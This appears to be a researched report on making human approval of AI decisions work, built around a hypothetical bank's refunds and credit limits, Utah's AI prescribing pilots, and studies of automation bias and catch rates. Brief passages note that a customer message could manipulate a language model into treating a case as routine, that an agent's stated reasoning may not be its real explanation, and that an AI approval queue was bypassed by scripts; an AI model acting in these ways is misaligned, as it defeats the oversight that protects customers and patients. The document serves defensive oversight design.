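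Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests). He pointed to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna wrongly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

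According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* of 24 August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The plaintiffs planned to ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other policyholders as well, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Automation bias, fatigue and rare errors

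A low catch rate can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Automation bias makes reviewers accept a wrong recommendation that they would have rejected on their own. Measuring it directly requires giving similar cases to people with and without the recommendation, and comparing their decisions where the recommendation is wrong. The 13.6% figure doesn't establish automation bias, because nobody knows how many testers would have recognised the dangerous command in any setting.

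This comparison also needs a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that in hiring, for example, the company that built the system and the employer using it may define fairness differently. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that an oversight arrangement is prone to automation bias. The comparison is easier for the bank's refunds, because its policy usually determines whether the customer should get her money back.

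Fatigue builds up over a shift, which could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. But the testers who had approved 50 harmless prompts had also learned to expect harmless ones. A break would help less with this habit than with fatigue, because the approver returns to the same queue with the same expectation.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested and not relying on a machine. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools among other objects in pictures missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues explained this mainly by people wanting more evidence before answering "yes". After many pictures without a tool, they were quicker to say that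 there was nothing there, although they could see as well as before.

Looking for a tool in a picture is different from comparing a refund with an account history, so the bank shouldn't apply these percentages to its own reviews. The direction of the effect is still a concern. If an employee reviews 30 credit-limit decisions a day and 3% are wrong, they see about one error a day. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also checked less when it expected fewer errors.

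The rule for deciding when review pays, p × L × d > c, assumes that the catch rate d doesn't depend on the error rate p. If the assistant improved so that 2% of its credit refusals were wrong instead of 3%, reviewing a refusal with a catch rate of 60% would still be worth $12, more than the $8 it costs. But if the catch rate also fell to 35% because errors were rarer, the review would be worth $7, less than it costs. Even if the bank kept reviewing every refusal, the share that was wrong and still reached customers would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%, even though the assistant had improved.

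How often a reviewer sees an error also depends on whether they review every answer or only those the automated check holds. In the earlier example of 1,000 billing answers, the check held 100, and 40 of those were wrong. Of the 900 it passed, one in 90 was wrong, so a reviewer who had to approve those as well would spend most of the day confirming correct answers.

### Reviewers who could check the source

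The best evidence in favour of human review comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company that sued. Only 6% of these defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the company's papers for mistakes. They have about four minutes for each file, and the average file is 55 pages long.

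In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 188 cases in which a court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the company requesting the judgment should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, and the court had rejected none of the six for those defects.

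The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Its AI model first picks out quotations and tables from the file. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original document and discards any it can't find. The model bases its recommendation on what is left, and the reviewer can open the cited page. This check rules out invented citations, but not irrelevant ones.

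Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

Most of the requirements were satisfied, so overall accuracy says little about catching errors. Worledge and colleagues also give the results separately for defective and valid cases:

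| Type of defect | Reviews of defective cases | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Valid cases rejected without | Valid cases rejected with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Company should correct it first | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

These catch rates are based on few cases. The rise from 73% to 82% is a difference of one review, and the one from 61% to 94% is a difference of six. The fall in wrongly rejected cases is better supported, since valid cases were much more common. Anthropic's experiment couldn't show such a fall.

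Even the students without the assistant did far better than the court. They had a checklist of the requirements, which court staff did not, and more than twice as much time. The court's staff have more experience, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference. Six defective cases are too few to estimate the court's catch rate precisely, but they suggest that human review of the same kind of decision can be useful or nearly useless depending on the conditions.

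Automation bias persisted. On every type of requirement where the assistant made mistakes, some students appeared to follow its wrong recommendation when they would have answered correctly working alone. But students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

For the bank, the study's most important limit is that the AI assistant made no decisions. It helped people look for defects in papers that a debt buyer had filed, so the study is a better test of a person working with an AI helper than of a person approving an AI's own decision. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept, and the court would still need a trial with its own staff and its usual four minutes.

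### Where human approval works

The most general evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. As Li, Liu and colleagues summarise it, the combinations did better than people alone but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI, and to make it worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a refund does, rather than creating something.

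Results varied widely across the 106 experiments, and the default-judgment study is an exception to their average. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students working with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of them. These gains were only one to three percentage points and could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the students and the assistant made different mistakes and the students had a way to find out which was right.

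Being able to check a recommendation seems to matter more than whether the software explains it. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment saw marks explaining how much each characteristic had counted for or against the applicant. They could see that the model had marked a woman down for being a woman, but they had no information on the screen about who would do the job better. By contrast, a law student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December can open the page and check the date. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence that people could check reduced this reliance.

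The assistant saved students the most time on requirements where they had to search many pages for a fact. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages is slow, but confirming it on a cited page takes seconds. Students with the assistant made 47% fewer errors on that requirement. The assistant reduced errors by only 5% on consistency between two documents, which students could already check by looking in a couple of known places.

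Reviewers need enough time to catch errors, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will. A doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds, and the ICO found hiring managers who had the authority to read every answer but spent their time on the best candidates. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could presumably have taken longer over each prompt, but most approved the dangerous one. Each prompt interrupted the work they thought the study was about, whereas the law students' task was to review.

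These settings differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much each condition contributes. Nobody has yet tested one group of reviewers on real customer decisions while separately varying their time, their evidence and the frequency of errors. A bank that gave its staff citations but only 1.2 seconds to read them would have no reason to expect the students' results.

The bank's own case types fall at different points on this range. A large refund for a duplicate fee should be easy to review well, because the answer is in two lines of the account and three minutes is long enough to read them. When a refund depends on whether the customer's story is believable, the reviewer can't look up the answer. Credit-limit decisions get twelve minutes, but the reviewer has to judge whether someone will be able to repay, and she won't learn for months whether she was right. The assistant may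 already be better than the reviewer on those cases, and the meta-analysis found that adding a person tends to make results worse when the AI is the better of the two.

The assumed catch rate of 60% is close to the lowest result in the table for unaided students, who had training, a checklist and time, so it is a reasonable target for the bank but a poor estimate for an untested review queue. Before hiring the ten people it needs for these reviews, the bank should check that reviewers can beat the break-even rates of 44% for large refunds and 27% for credit refusals. It can measure the catch rate separately for refunds and credit limits, using a few hundred cases with known errors, some of them reviewed at the end of a shift.

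## Specifying and staffing the approval step

A rule such as "a person approves large refunds" is too vague for employees to apply consistently. If the assistant pays $150 as three refunds of $50, employees might disagree about whether that counts as a large refund. If a request has waited all day without an answer, one employee might pay it and another might cancel it. The bank can't staff the approval step, or measure how well it works, until it has written down what should happen in such cases.

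### Writing the gate down

The table specifies a gate for the bank's large refunds. The details are invented, including the $50 line between small and large refunds.

| Part of the gate | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Software queues a refund if it would take the customer's total refunds over 30 days above $50 |
| Approver and authority | A trained member of the refunds team, who can decide refunds of up to $500 without asking a manager |
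| Evidence shown | The exact payment the system will make, the account entries behind it, and the current policy |
| Permitted answers | Approve, change the amount, refuse, or pass to a manager, with a reason each time |
| Time limit | Four working hours |
| What happens on silence | The refund stays unpaid and moves to a deputy, then to the manager after another four hours |
| Record | The approver's name, when the case arrived, when they opened and closed it, what they saw, their answer and their reason |
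| Expiry | The approval covers one payment for 24 hours, and lapses if the amount, the receiving account or the fee history changes |

Ordinary software should apply the trigger for human approval, because a customer's message could manipulate a language model into treating the case as routine. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, gives this reason for using fixed rules to grade requests. The rules can combine the type of action with warning signs such as an unusual time of day or a burst of similar requests.

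The rule for what happens when no reviewer responds needs the most thought. Holding a refund is usually safe, but holding a request to freeze a stolen card lets the thief keep spending. The bank should never send a credit refusal just because nobody reviewed it, yet holding it indefinitely leaves the customer without an answer. For each action, the bank has to decide whether acting or waiting does less harm. Jarmak also recommends an emergency bypass that records who used it, why, the scope of the exception, the evidence they had, and the required follow-up.

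To test the wording, the bank could give two employees the written gate and the same 30 cases, including some awkward ones. They would separately mark which cases need approval and what happens next. The bank should rewrite the rule wherever their answers differ.

### What published frameworks specify

In the first version of its guidance, published in January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) told organisations to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions and to audit their approvals regularly, but did not say what to measure. The May edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, lists warning signs: reviewers who rarely override the agent, who answer very quickly, or whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. It also suggests asking reviewers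 for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action.

The American standards agency NIST gives more general guidance in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The agency asks organisations to define who oversees AI systems, document the process, and be able to override a system or switch it off. Two banks could follow this guidance and build completely different approval steps. NIST is now revising the framework.

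AWS gives the most detail about how a gate should run, though it also sells the services it recommends for building one.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for AI agents in drug development. They work mainly for the drug company AstraZeneca, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the clinical research company IQVIA. They treat human review as a control that the organisation must validate, and they don't let it lower the risk grade that determines how much testing a system needs. The grade is

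R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact),

where A rises from 1 for an agent that only looks up information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. Each multiplier starts at 1 and rises as mistakes become harder to undo, harder to explain or more harmful to patients. The values are illustrative, and a company can adjust them.

A should reflect what the agent could do if a control failed, as well as what the procedure allows. Suppose the bank replaces patient impact with customer impact and sets the multipliers for customer impact and reversibility at 1.25 each. An assistant that can only recommend refunds has an A of 5 and a grade of 7.8 ("moderate"). An assistant that holds the credentials to make payments has an A of 7 and a grade of 10.9 ("high"), even if the procedure requires a person to approve every payment. The bank can lower the grade by removing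 the credentials, but not by adding an approver.

The table compares the four frameworks on each part of a gate.

| Part of the gate | IMDA | NIST | AWS | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, plus limits set by users | Left open | Tiers by risk, assigned by fixed rules | Approval points named for each use |
| Approver | Someone with training and subject knowledge | Defined roles | One or more reviewers, depending on risk | Someone with enough information, authority and time |
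| Evidence | A short request that makes the risk clear | Left open | The action, reasoning, sources and consequences | Enough to reveal earlier failures |
| Answers | Approve, reject or edit | Override or switch off | Approve or deny, and sometimes edit | Approve, pause or stop |
| Time limit | Left open | Left open | Required, but of any length | Early enough to prevent the harm |
| Silence | Deny | Left open | Pass to someone else or, typically, block | A fail-safe stop, without details |
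| Record | Override rates and response times | Documented processes | Reviewer, times, action, decision and escalations | Enough to reconstruct what happened |
| Expiry | Left open | Left open | Limits on standing approvals | Left open |

None of the four sets a minimum share of errors that approvers must catch. VITAL comes closest because it requires tests with pass marks, but it lets each organisation set the marks. The bank's existing break-even catch rates, 44% for large refunds and 27% for credit refusals, are suitable pass marks.

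AWS counts the agent's reasoning as part of the context a reviewer needs, but IMDA warns that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be the real explanation for what it did. The bank could show the account entries first and keep the assistant's reasoning behind a link, so that the reviewer forms a view of the facts before reading an argument for one answer.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is a much shorter public example. Agencies must write down what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval, and they add a log if they think one is appropriate. Before releasing a low-risk output, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that," which makes one person responsible for a mistake but doesn't help that person find it.

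### How a gate fails

The software also has to enforce the written approval rule. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an AI agent was not allowed to make alone, but an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a component was missing, and some commands ran without the required validation. The system could report that an action needed a person's approval while the action went ahead without it.

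The table gives six ways for the bank's gate to fail.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A time-out releases the case | Payments with no approver, made just as the time limit expires | Hold the case and pass it to a deputy |
| The approver sees the message but not the action | Payments that don't match the approved messages | Show the payment instruction itself |
| The action changes after approval | Payments that differ from the stored instruction | Pay only an exact match, and ask again after any change |
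| Someone reuses an approval for a later case | One approval number on several payments | Make each approval work once and then expire |
| The queue grows until people skim | More cases waiting, and less time spent on each | Add reviewers, or send them fewer cases |
| Work arrives in pieces that stay under the limit | Many refunds just below $50, several to the same customer | Apply the limit to the customer's total |

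An approver who reads only the message might see a note about a $20 refund while the instruction behind it pays $200. A screen that shows only the final proposal can also hide errors. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer at the end of a process may reject an implausible result but can't notice that the agent missed a record earlier, unless the screen shows what the agent retrieved. Asking for approval too early gives the person little control over what the agent produces afterwards. The bank's approval step should come after the assistant has set the amount and the receiving account, and before any money moves.

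To stop changes after approval, software can compute a fingerprint of the approved instruction, and the payment system can refuse any instruction that doesn't match. The account can also change while a request waits. For example, a colleague might refund the same fee over the phone, so software should read the account again just before paying.

Some organisations reuse approvals. AWS allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once and let matching ones through, as long as the approval is narrow and can be revoked. The riskiest operations should either not qualify or require a person to reconfirm the approval at set intervals. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, handles this. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project, but the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. At the bank, a standing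 approval could cover refunding a late fee of up to $20 that was charged twice in one month. An approval for "goodwill refunds" would be too broad, because almost any refund could fit it.

A large refund can be split into smaller ones without anyone intending it. A customer who asks about three $50 fees in three separate chats gets three refunds, each too small to need approval on its own. Basing approval on each customer's 30-day total catches these refunds. It also sends a customer's third $20 refund in a month to the approval queue, so the bank should expect a few more cases than its 360 large refunds.

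*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, points out that describing a safeguard in a document doesn't enforce it. The survey found much less complete evidence about agents that change live systems than about agents that only read from them.

The bank should therefore try to break its approval gate before using it. Jarmak recommends doing this in an isolated environment by approving, refusing, changing and cancelling requests, letting some expire, trying to reuse old approvals, and removing each component in turn. No route must let a refused payment through. Jarmak also recommends asking approvers which risk they think they are checking for. If the bank wants them to look for duplicate refunds but they think they are checking the tone of the message, the gate will fail even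 if the software works perfectly.

### How many reviewers the bank needs

Suppose the bank reviews every credit-limit decision and large refund before release, and checks a sample of 80 billing answers afterwards.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-limit decisions | 200 | 12 | 2,400 |
| Large refunds | 360 | 3 | 1,080 |
| Sample of billing answers | 80 | 1 | 80 |
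| Total | 640 | | 3,560 |

At 360 minutes per reviewer, this takes 9.9 reviewers. Ten people would have only 40 minutes to spare between them. If one were ill, the team would fall 320 minutes behind, or about 27 credit decisions. A team of twelve could manage with two absent.

The staffing calculation leaves out billing answers that the automated checks hold. At the threshold from the bank's pilot, the checks hold 2,000 a day, and reviewing them takes another 5.6 people. These reviewers should probably work from a separate queue, so that a rush of one-minute billing questions doesn't reduce the time for credit decisions.

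Suppose a fault in the billing system charges some fees twice, and the number of large refund requests doubles to 720. The team would then have 4,640 minutes of work a day, enough for 12.9 reviewers. Ten reviewers who kept to three minutes per refund would fall behind by 1,040 minutes, or about 347 refunds, every day. After five days, more than 1,700 customers would be waiting. If demand then returned to normal, the team's 40 spare minutes a day would take 130 working days to clear the backlog.

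The reviewers would probably speed up. If they still spent 12 minutes on each credit decision, they would have about 1.6 minutes for each refund instead of three. If that halved the share of wrong refunds they caught, from 60% to 30%, the bank would pay about 15 wrong refunds a day instead of about nine and lose an extra $972. Paying for the missing 1,040 minutes of review would cost $693, so adding staff would be cheaper than letting reviewers skim.

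The bank should decide beforehand what a supervisor does when the queue passes a set length, such as half a day's work. The supervisor could borrow trained staff or look for a common cause, such as a billing fault, that one person can confirm before approving a single correction for every affected account. The supervisor should not release the oldest cases unread.

### Getting reviewers to catch more errors

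Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or when a mistake seemed to have worse consequences. These results support spending money first on a screen that shows the two relevant account entries beside the refund.

**Judging before seeing the recommendation.** The reviewer records a decision on the case before seeing the assistant's. In an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), measures that made people think first reduced reliance on wrong AI answers but did not eliminate it. Explanations alone did not reduce it. Participants liked the most effective measures least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The bank could use the method on one credit decision in five, chosen at random. If each took 15 minutes instead of 12, the extra 120 minutes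 a day would take a third of one reviewer's time. The bank would also learn how often staff disagree with the assistant when they haven't seen its answer.

Many approval screens ask for a reason only when someone refuses, so approving is quicker, which matters most when the queue is long. IMDA's framework suggests asking for a written reason for either answer. This removes the difference, but the framework gives no evidence of how many more errors it catches. The wording of the question probably matters too. A reviewer can answer "Have you checked this?" with a click, but has to open the account to answer "Which two entries show the duplicate fee?" At half a minute each, writing reasons for all 560 refunds and credit decisions would take 280 minutes a day, most of another reviewer's time. If the same sentence starts appearing in hundreds of cases, reviewers are pasting it.

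**Fewer and larger approvals.** If a customer disputes six fees, a reviewer can judge them together instead of answering six requests. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's whole plan before it starts, which may be more useful than a yes or no at each step. The earlier evidence from coding agents also supports this, since users rejected far more plans than single commands and caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But that evidence doesn't include a test of whether people catch more errors when the same work is grouped into larger approvals. Reviewers can also miss one bad item in a large bundle, so the bank should cap the bundle's size and pay only the items listed.

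Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. Their misses are probably correlated, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. With a correlation of 0.3, the pair would catch about 77%. If a credit refusal has a 3% chance of being wrong and a wrong refusal loses $1,000, the second reviewer then saves about $5 and costs $8. Even with independent misses the saving is only $7.20, so routine double review of refusals costs more than it saves. The break-even loss is about $1,100 if the misses are independent and about $1,600 if they are correlated. AWS allows for several reviewers on higher-risk operations but gives no figures for how many more errors they catch. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise they may just approve it without doing their own review.

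### Measuring whether review works

The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to read from the logs, and IMDA recommends tracking it, but it combines two very different things:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × s,

where p, d and s are, as before, the error rate, the catch rate and the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil. Suppose two reviewers each see 10,000 credit-limit decisions, 300 of them wrong.

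| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 180 | 41 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 139 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 13.7% |

The two reviewers have identical override rates, although the first fixes more than four times as many errors and the second does more harm than good. The rate also falls when the assistant improves. If only 1% of decisions were wrong, the first reviewer would overturn 0.6% of all decisions and could look careless while working as well as before. A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to investigate.

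A very short response time in the log can prove that nobody read the case, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer left the screen open. The log should also count edits as overrides. As Jarmak notes, if a reviewer corrects every request before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would have made a mistake each time without the reviewer.

The bank can plant known errors in the queue to measure the catch rate directly, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. Five planted refunds a day would take 15 minutes to review and produce 50 results in ten working days. If reviewers caught 30 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 72%, with its lower end just above the 44% needed to break even on large refunds. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Fifty planted errors split among ten reviewers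 would give only five results each, far too few to judge anyone individually.

The planted cases have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If the bank plants refunds of $9,000 while the real errors are duplicate payments of $150, it will overestimate how much its reviewers catch. Past complaints and errors found in sample review are good sources of realistic cases. Planting also raises the share of errors in the refund queue, from 3% to about 4.3% in this example. People tend to miss fewer errors when errors are more frequent, so the measured catch rate may be slightly higher than it would be without planted cases. The bank can avoid that problem by continuing to plant them.

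Somebody else has to recheck a sample of the reviewers' overrides, without knowing who made them, to estimate how many correct decisions reviewers wrongly overturn. Planted errors don't measure this. If most of the overturned refusals were correct, the bank should retrain its reviewers or clarify its credit policy before it asks them to intervene more often.

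## Reducing human review in stages

Once the bank knows how many errors its reviewers catch, it can consider giving them fewer cases. It should do so gradually, because a new assistant has no record with the bank's customers, and less review also means less evidence about how well the assistant works. A cautious bank would go through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What permits the next stage | What reverses it |
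|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen running | The assistant answers real questions, but customers get only the employees' answers | Labelled comparisons show few errors in any type of case and no grave ones | A serious fault, which goes back to the developers |
| Approval of every case | An employee approves each output before it takes effect | The release rule passes its test, and reviewers catch enough planted errors for their approvals to count as evidence | More errors than the unseen run predicted |
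| Review of every case afterwards | Outputs take effect at once, and an employee checks them all within a day | Errors stay within the limit for several weeks, and the bank corrects them before they do lasting harm | One grave error, or an error rate above the limit |
| Sample review | An employee checks a random share | The bank stays at this stage | An alarm from the sample, or a change in the assistant, its customers or the policy |

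In the first stage, employees answer customers without seeing the assistant's draft, so the draft can't influence their judgement. Where the two answers differ, a third person should decide which is right without knowing who wrote which, because employees make mistakes too. A silent run like this revealed a badly set threshold in Google's mammography system. But a silent run can't show how customers would respond to the assistant, because they are replying to the employee.

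If the bank reviews every case after release instead of before, customers get their answers sooner but staff do the same amount of work. Checking 8,000 billing answers takes 22 reviewers either way. Reviewing afterwards can also change the bank's legal position, because under the UK rules a significant decision that nobody reviews beforehand is solely automated and needs the safeguards.

Starting with a small share of customers makes the two middle stages affordable. If the assistant handles 5% of billing questions, it writes 400 answers a day, and checking them takes 1.1 reviewers. If 5% of those answers are wrong, 20 customers a day are affected, compared with 400 if the assistant handled every billing question. The bank should choose these customers at random, because volunteers may ask simpler questions than other customers.

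AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* classifies any increase in an agent's autonomy as a high-risk change, which a technical lead and a business owner should both approve after automated tests. The bank could treat each move to a later stage the same way, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

Some decisions should never reach the last stage. The bank calculated that reviewing large refunds and credit refusals before they reach customers saves more than it costs if reviewers catch enough errors, so these decisions can stay in the second stage permanently.

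### The Utah prescribing pilots

Utah has published detailed rules for reducing doctors' review of AI prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside specific state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, to gather evidence on whether those rules should change.

The company Doctronic launched the first prescribing pilot in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines that patients already take for chronic conditions. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to *Prescription Refills by AI?*, the evidence before launch was company data in which the AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Deciding whether a long-standing prescription still suits a patient is a different task, so that figure is weak evidence of how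 well the AI handles renewals.

According to Healthesystems, the original plan was for a doctor to approve renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and review those for the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctors would then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal.

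That answered the board's worry only for the first phase. Two weeks later, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state decided not to require access to patients' full health records. One of its reasons was again that doctors reviewed every renewal. In both cases the state relied on a review that would end if the pilot went well.

The missing records can also make the doctors' approval weaker evidence that a renewal is safe. Without them, the AI relies on the patient's pharmacy dispensing history, which doesn't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or recent hospital stays. If the reviewing doctor sees only that history, the doctor can agree with the AI on a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out.

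The state tightened the pilot while it was running. It removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative, from the list. The May memorandum also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and that any "yes" go to a doctor.

The pilot originally needed 250 renewals in total to leave the first phase, but each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The old rule was weak because 250 renewals across 190 medicines average little more than one each.

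The published results are limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in mid-July, though the company expected to stop this soon. Because a doctor could still stop each mistake, these results can't show what happens without that review. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to continue it after that.

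Two later pilots follow the same sequence. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health's AI goes further and issues first prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
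| Task | Renewals for chronic conditions | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Approved beforehand | First 250 renewals in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients in the original plan | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient, daily |
| After that | Random sample of about 10% | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

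Nolla's AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, based on photographs of the face and answers to fixed questions. Software blocks or escalates the case of anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. A wrong choice within those limits will usually do little harm, so acne is a sensible place to begin. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot still raises federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

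The state's description of the acne stages differs in some details. Two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, followed by weekly reviews and later a monthly audit of at least 10%. A company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then stops prescribing alone and doctors review every case again.

Utah's main test for reducing review is how often doctors agree with the AI, and this is the weakest part of its design. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla needs at least 95%. A doctor who approved everything unread would produce 100% agreement and move the company to the next stage fastest. Requiring two doctors helps only if both read the case. The state could make the figure more informative by having doctors record their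 own decision on some cases before they see the AI's, or by planting errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

### What 100 clean cases prove

If doctors find nothing wrong in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the same calculation the bank used to count labels for a release rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. A system that makes mistakes in 2% of prescriptions would still have a 13% chance of making none in the first 100. If doctors find no errors in 500 prescriptions, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

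Nolla may not complete 100 cases without a disagreement. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of such a run would be less than 2%. Some disagreements will be matters of preference, so the state has to decide beforehand which ones count as errors.

The 3% limit also depends on the doctors catching every error. If they catch 60% of errors, the same clean run shows only that the error rate is below about 5%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers who approved coding commands did, the limit rises to about 22%.

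Rare conditions need separate evidence. Utah requires the acne system to catch every condition that should block a prescription. But if only ten of the 100 patients had such a condition, ten correct blocks would be consistent with a system that misses up to 26% of such cases. Testers can get more evidence by inventing as many patients with these conditions, such as pregnancy, as they need.

A stage that ends after a set number of cases can also be too short. A popular app might reach 100 patients within days, before any of them has had time to develop a skin reaction. The bank would have the same problem if its small share of customers produced 400 billing answers on the first day, before any of those customers had seen their next statement. Each stage should therefore have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of cases. Badagi and colleagues likewise treat consistently high scores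 over several weeks as strong evidence.

### Sampling 80 billing answers a day

Suppose the bank has reached the last stage and releases all 8,000 billing answers without prior review. An employee checks 80 of them each day, chosen at random, which takes 80 minutes and costs about $53. Normally 1% of the answers are wrong. The bank raises an alarm if the sample contains four or more errors. The chance of an alarm on any day is

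P(alarm) = 1 − P(0 errors) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3),

where the chance of exactly k errors is C(80, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁰⁻ᵏ, and C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 80.

| True error rate | Days with an alarm | Average days until an alarm | Wrong answers sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 0.9% | 115 | Not applicable (false alarm) |
| 2% | 7.7% | 13 | 2,100 |
| 3% | 22% | 4.6 | 1,100 |
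| 5% | 57% | 1.7 | 700 |
| 10% | 96% | 1.0 | 830 |

The bank would have about three false alarms a year. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the bank would find out in under two days on average, after about 700 wrong answers. A rise to only 2% would do more damage, because the alarm would take about two weeks to go off. The bank could add a second alarm for 15 errors in any ten days. At an error rate of 2%, about 63% of ten-day periods would trigger it, compared with less than 2% at the normal rate.

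These figures assume that the employee recognises every error in the sample. If she catches 60%, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%. The alarm then takes 4.6 days on average to go off, and about 1,800 wrong answers reach customers before it does.

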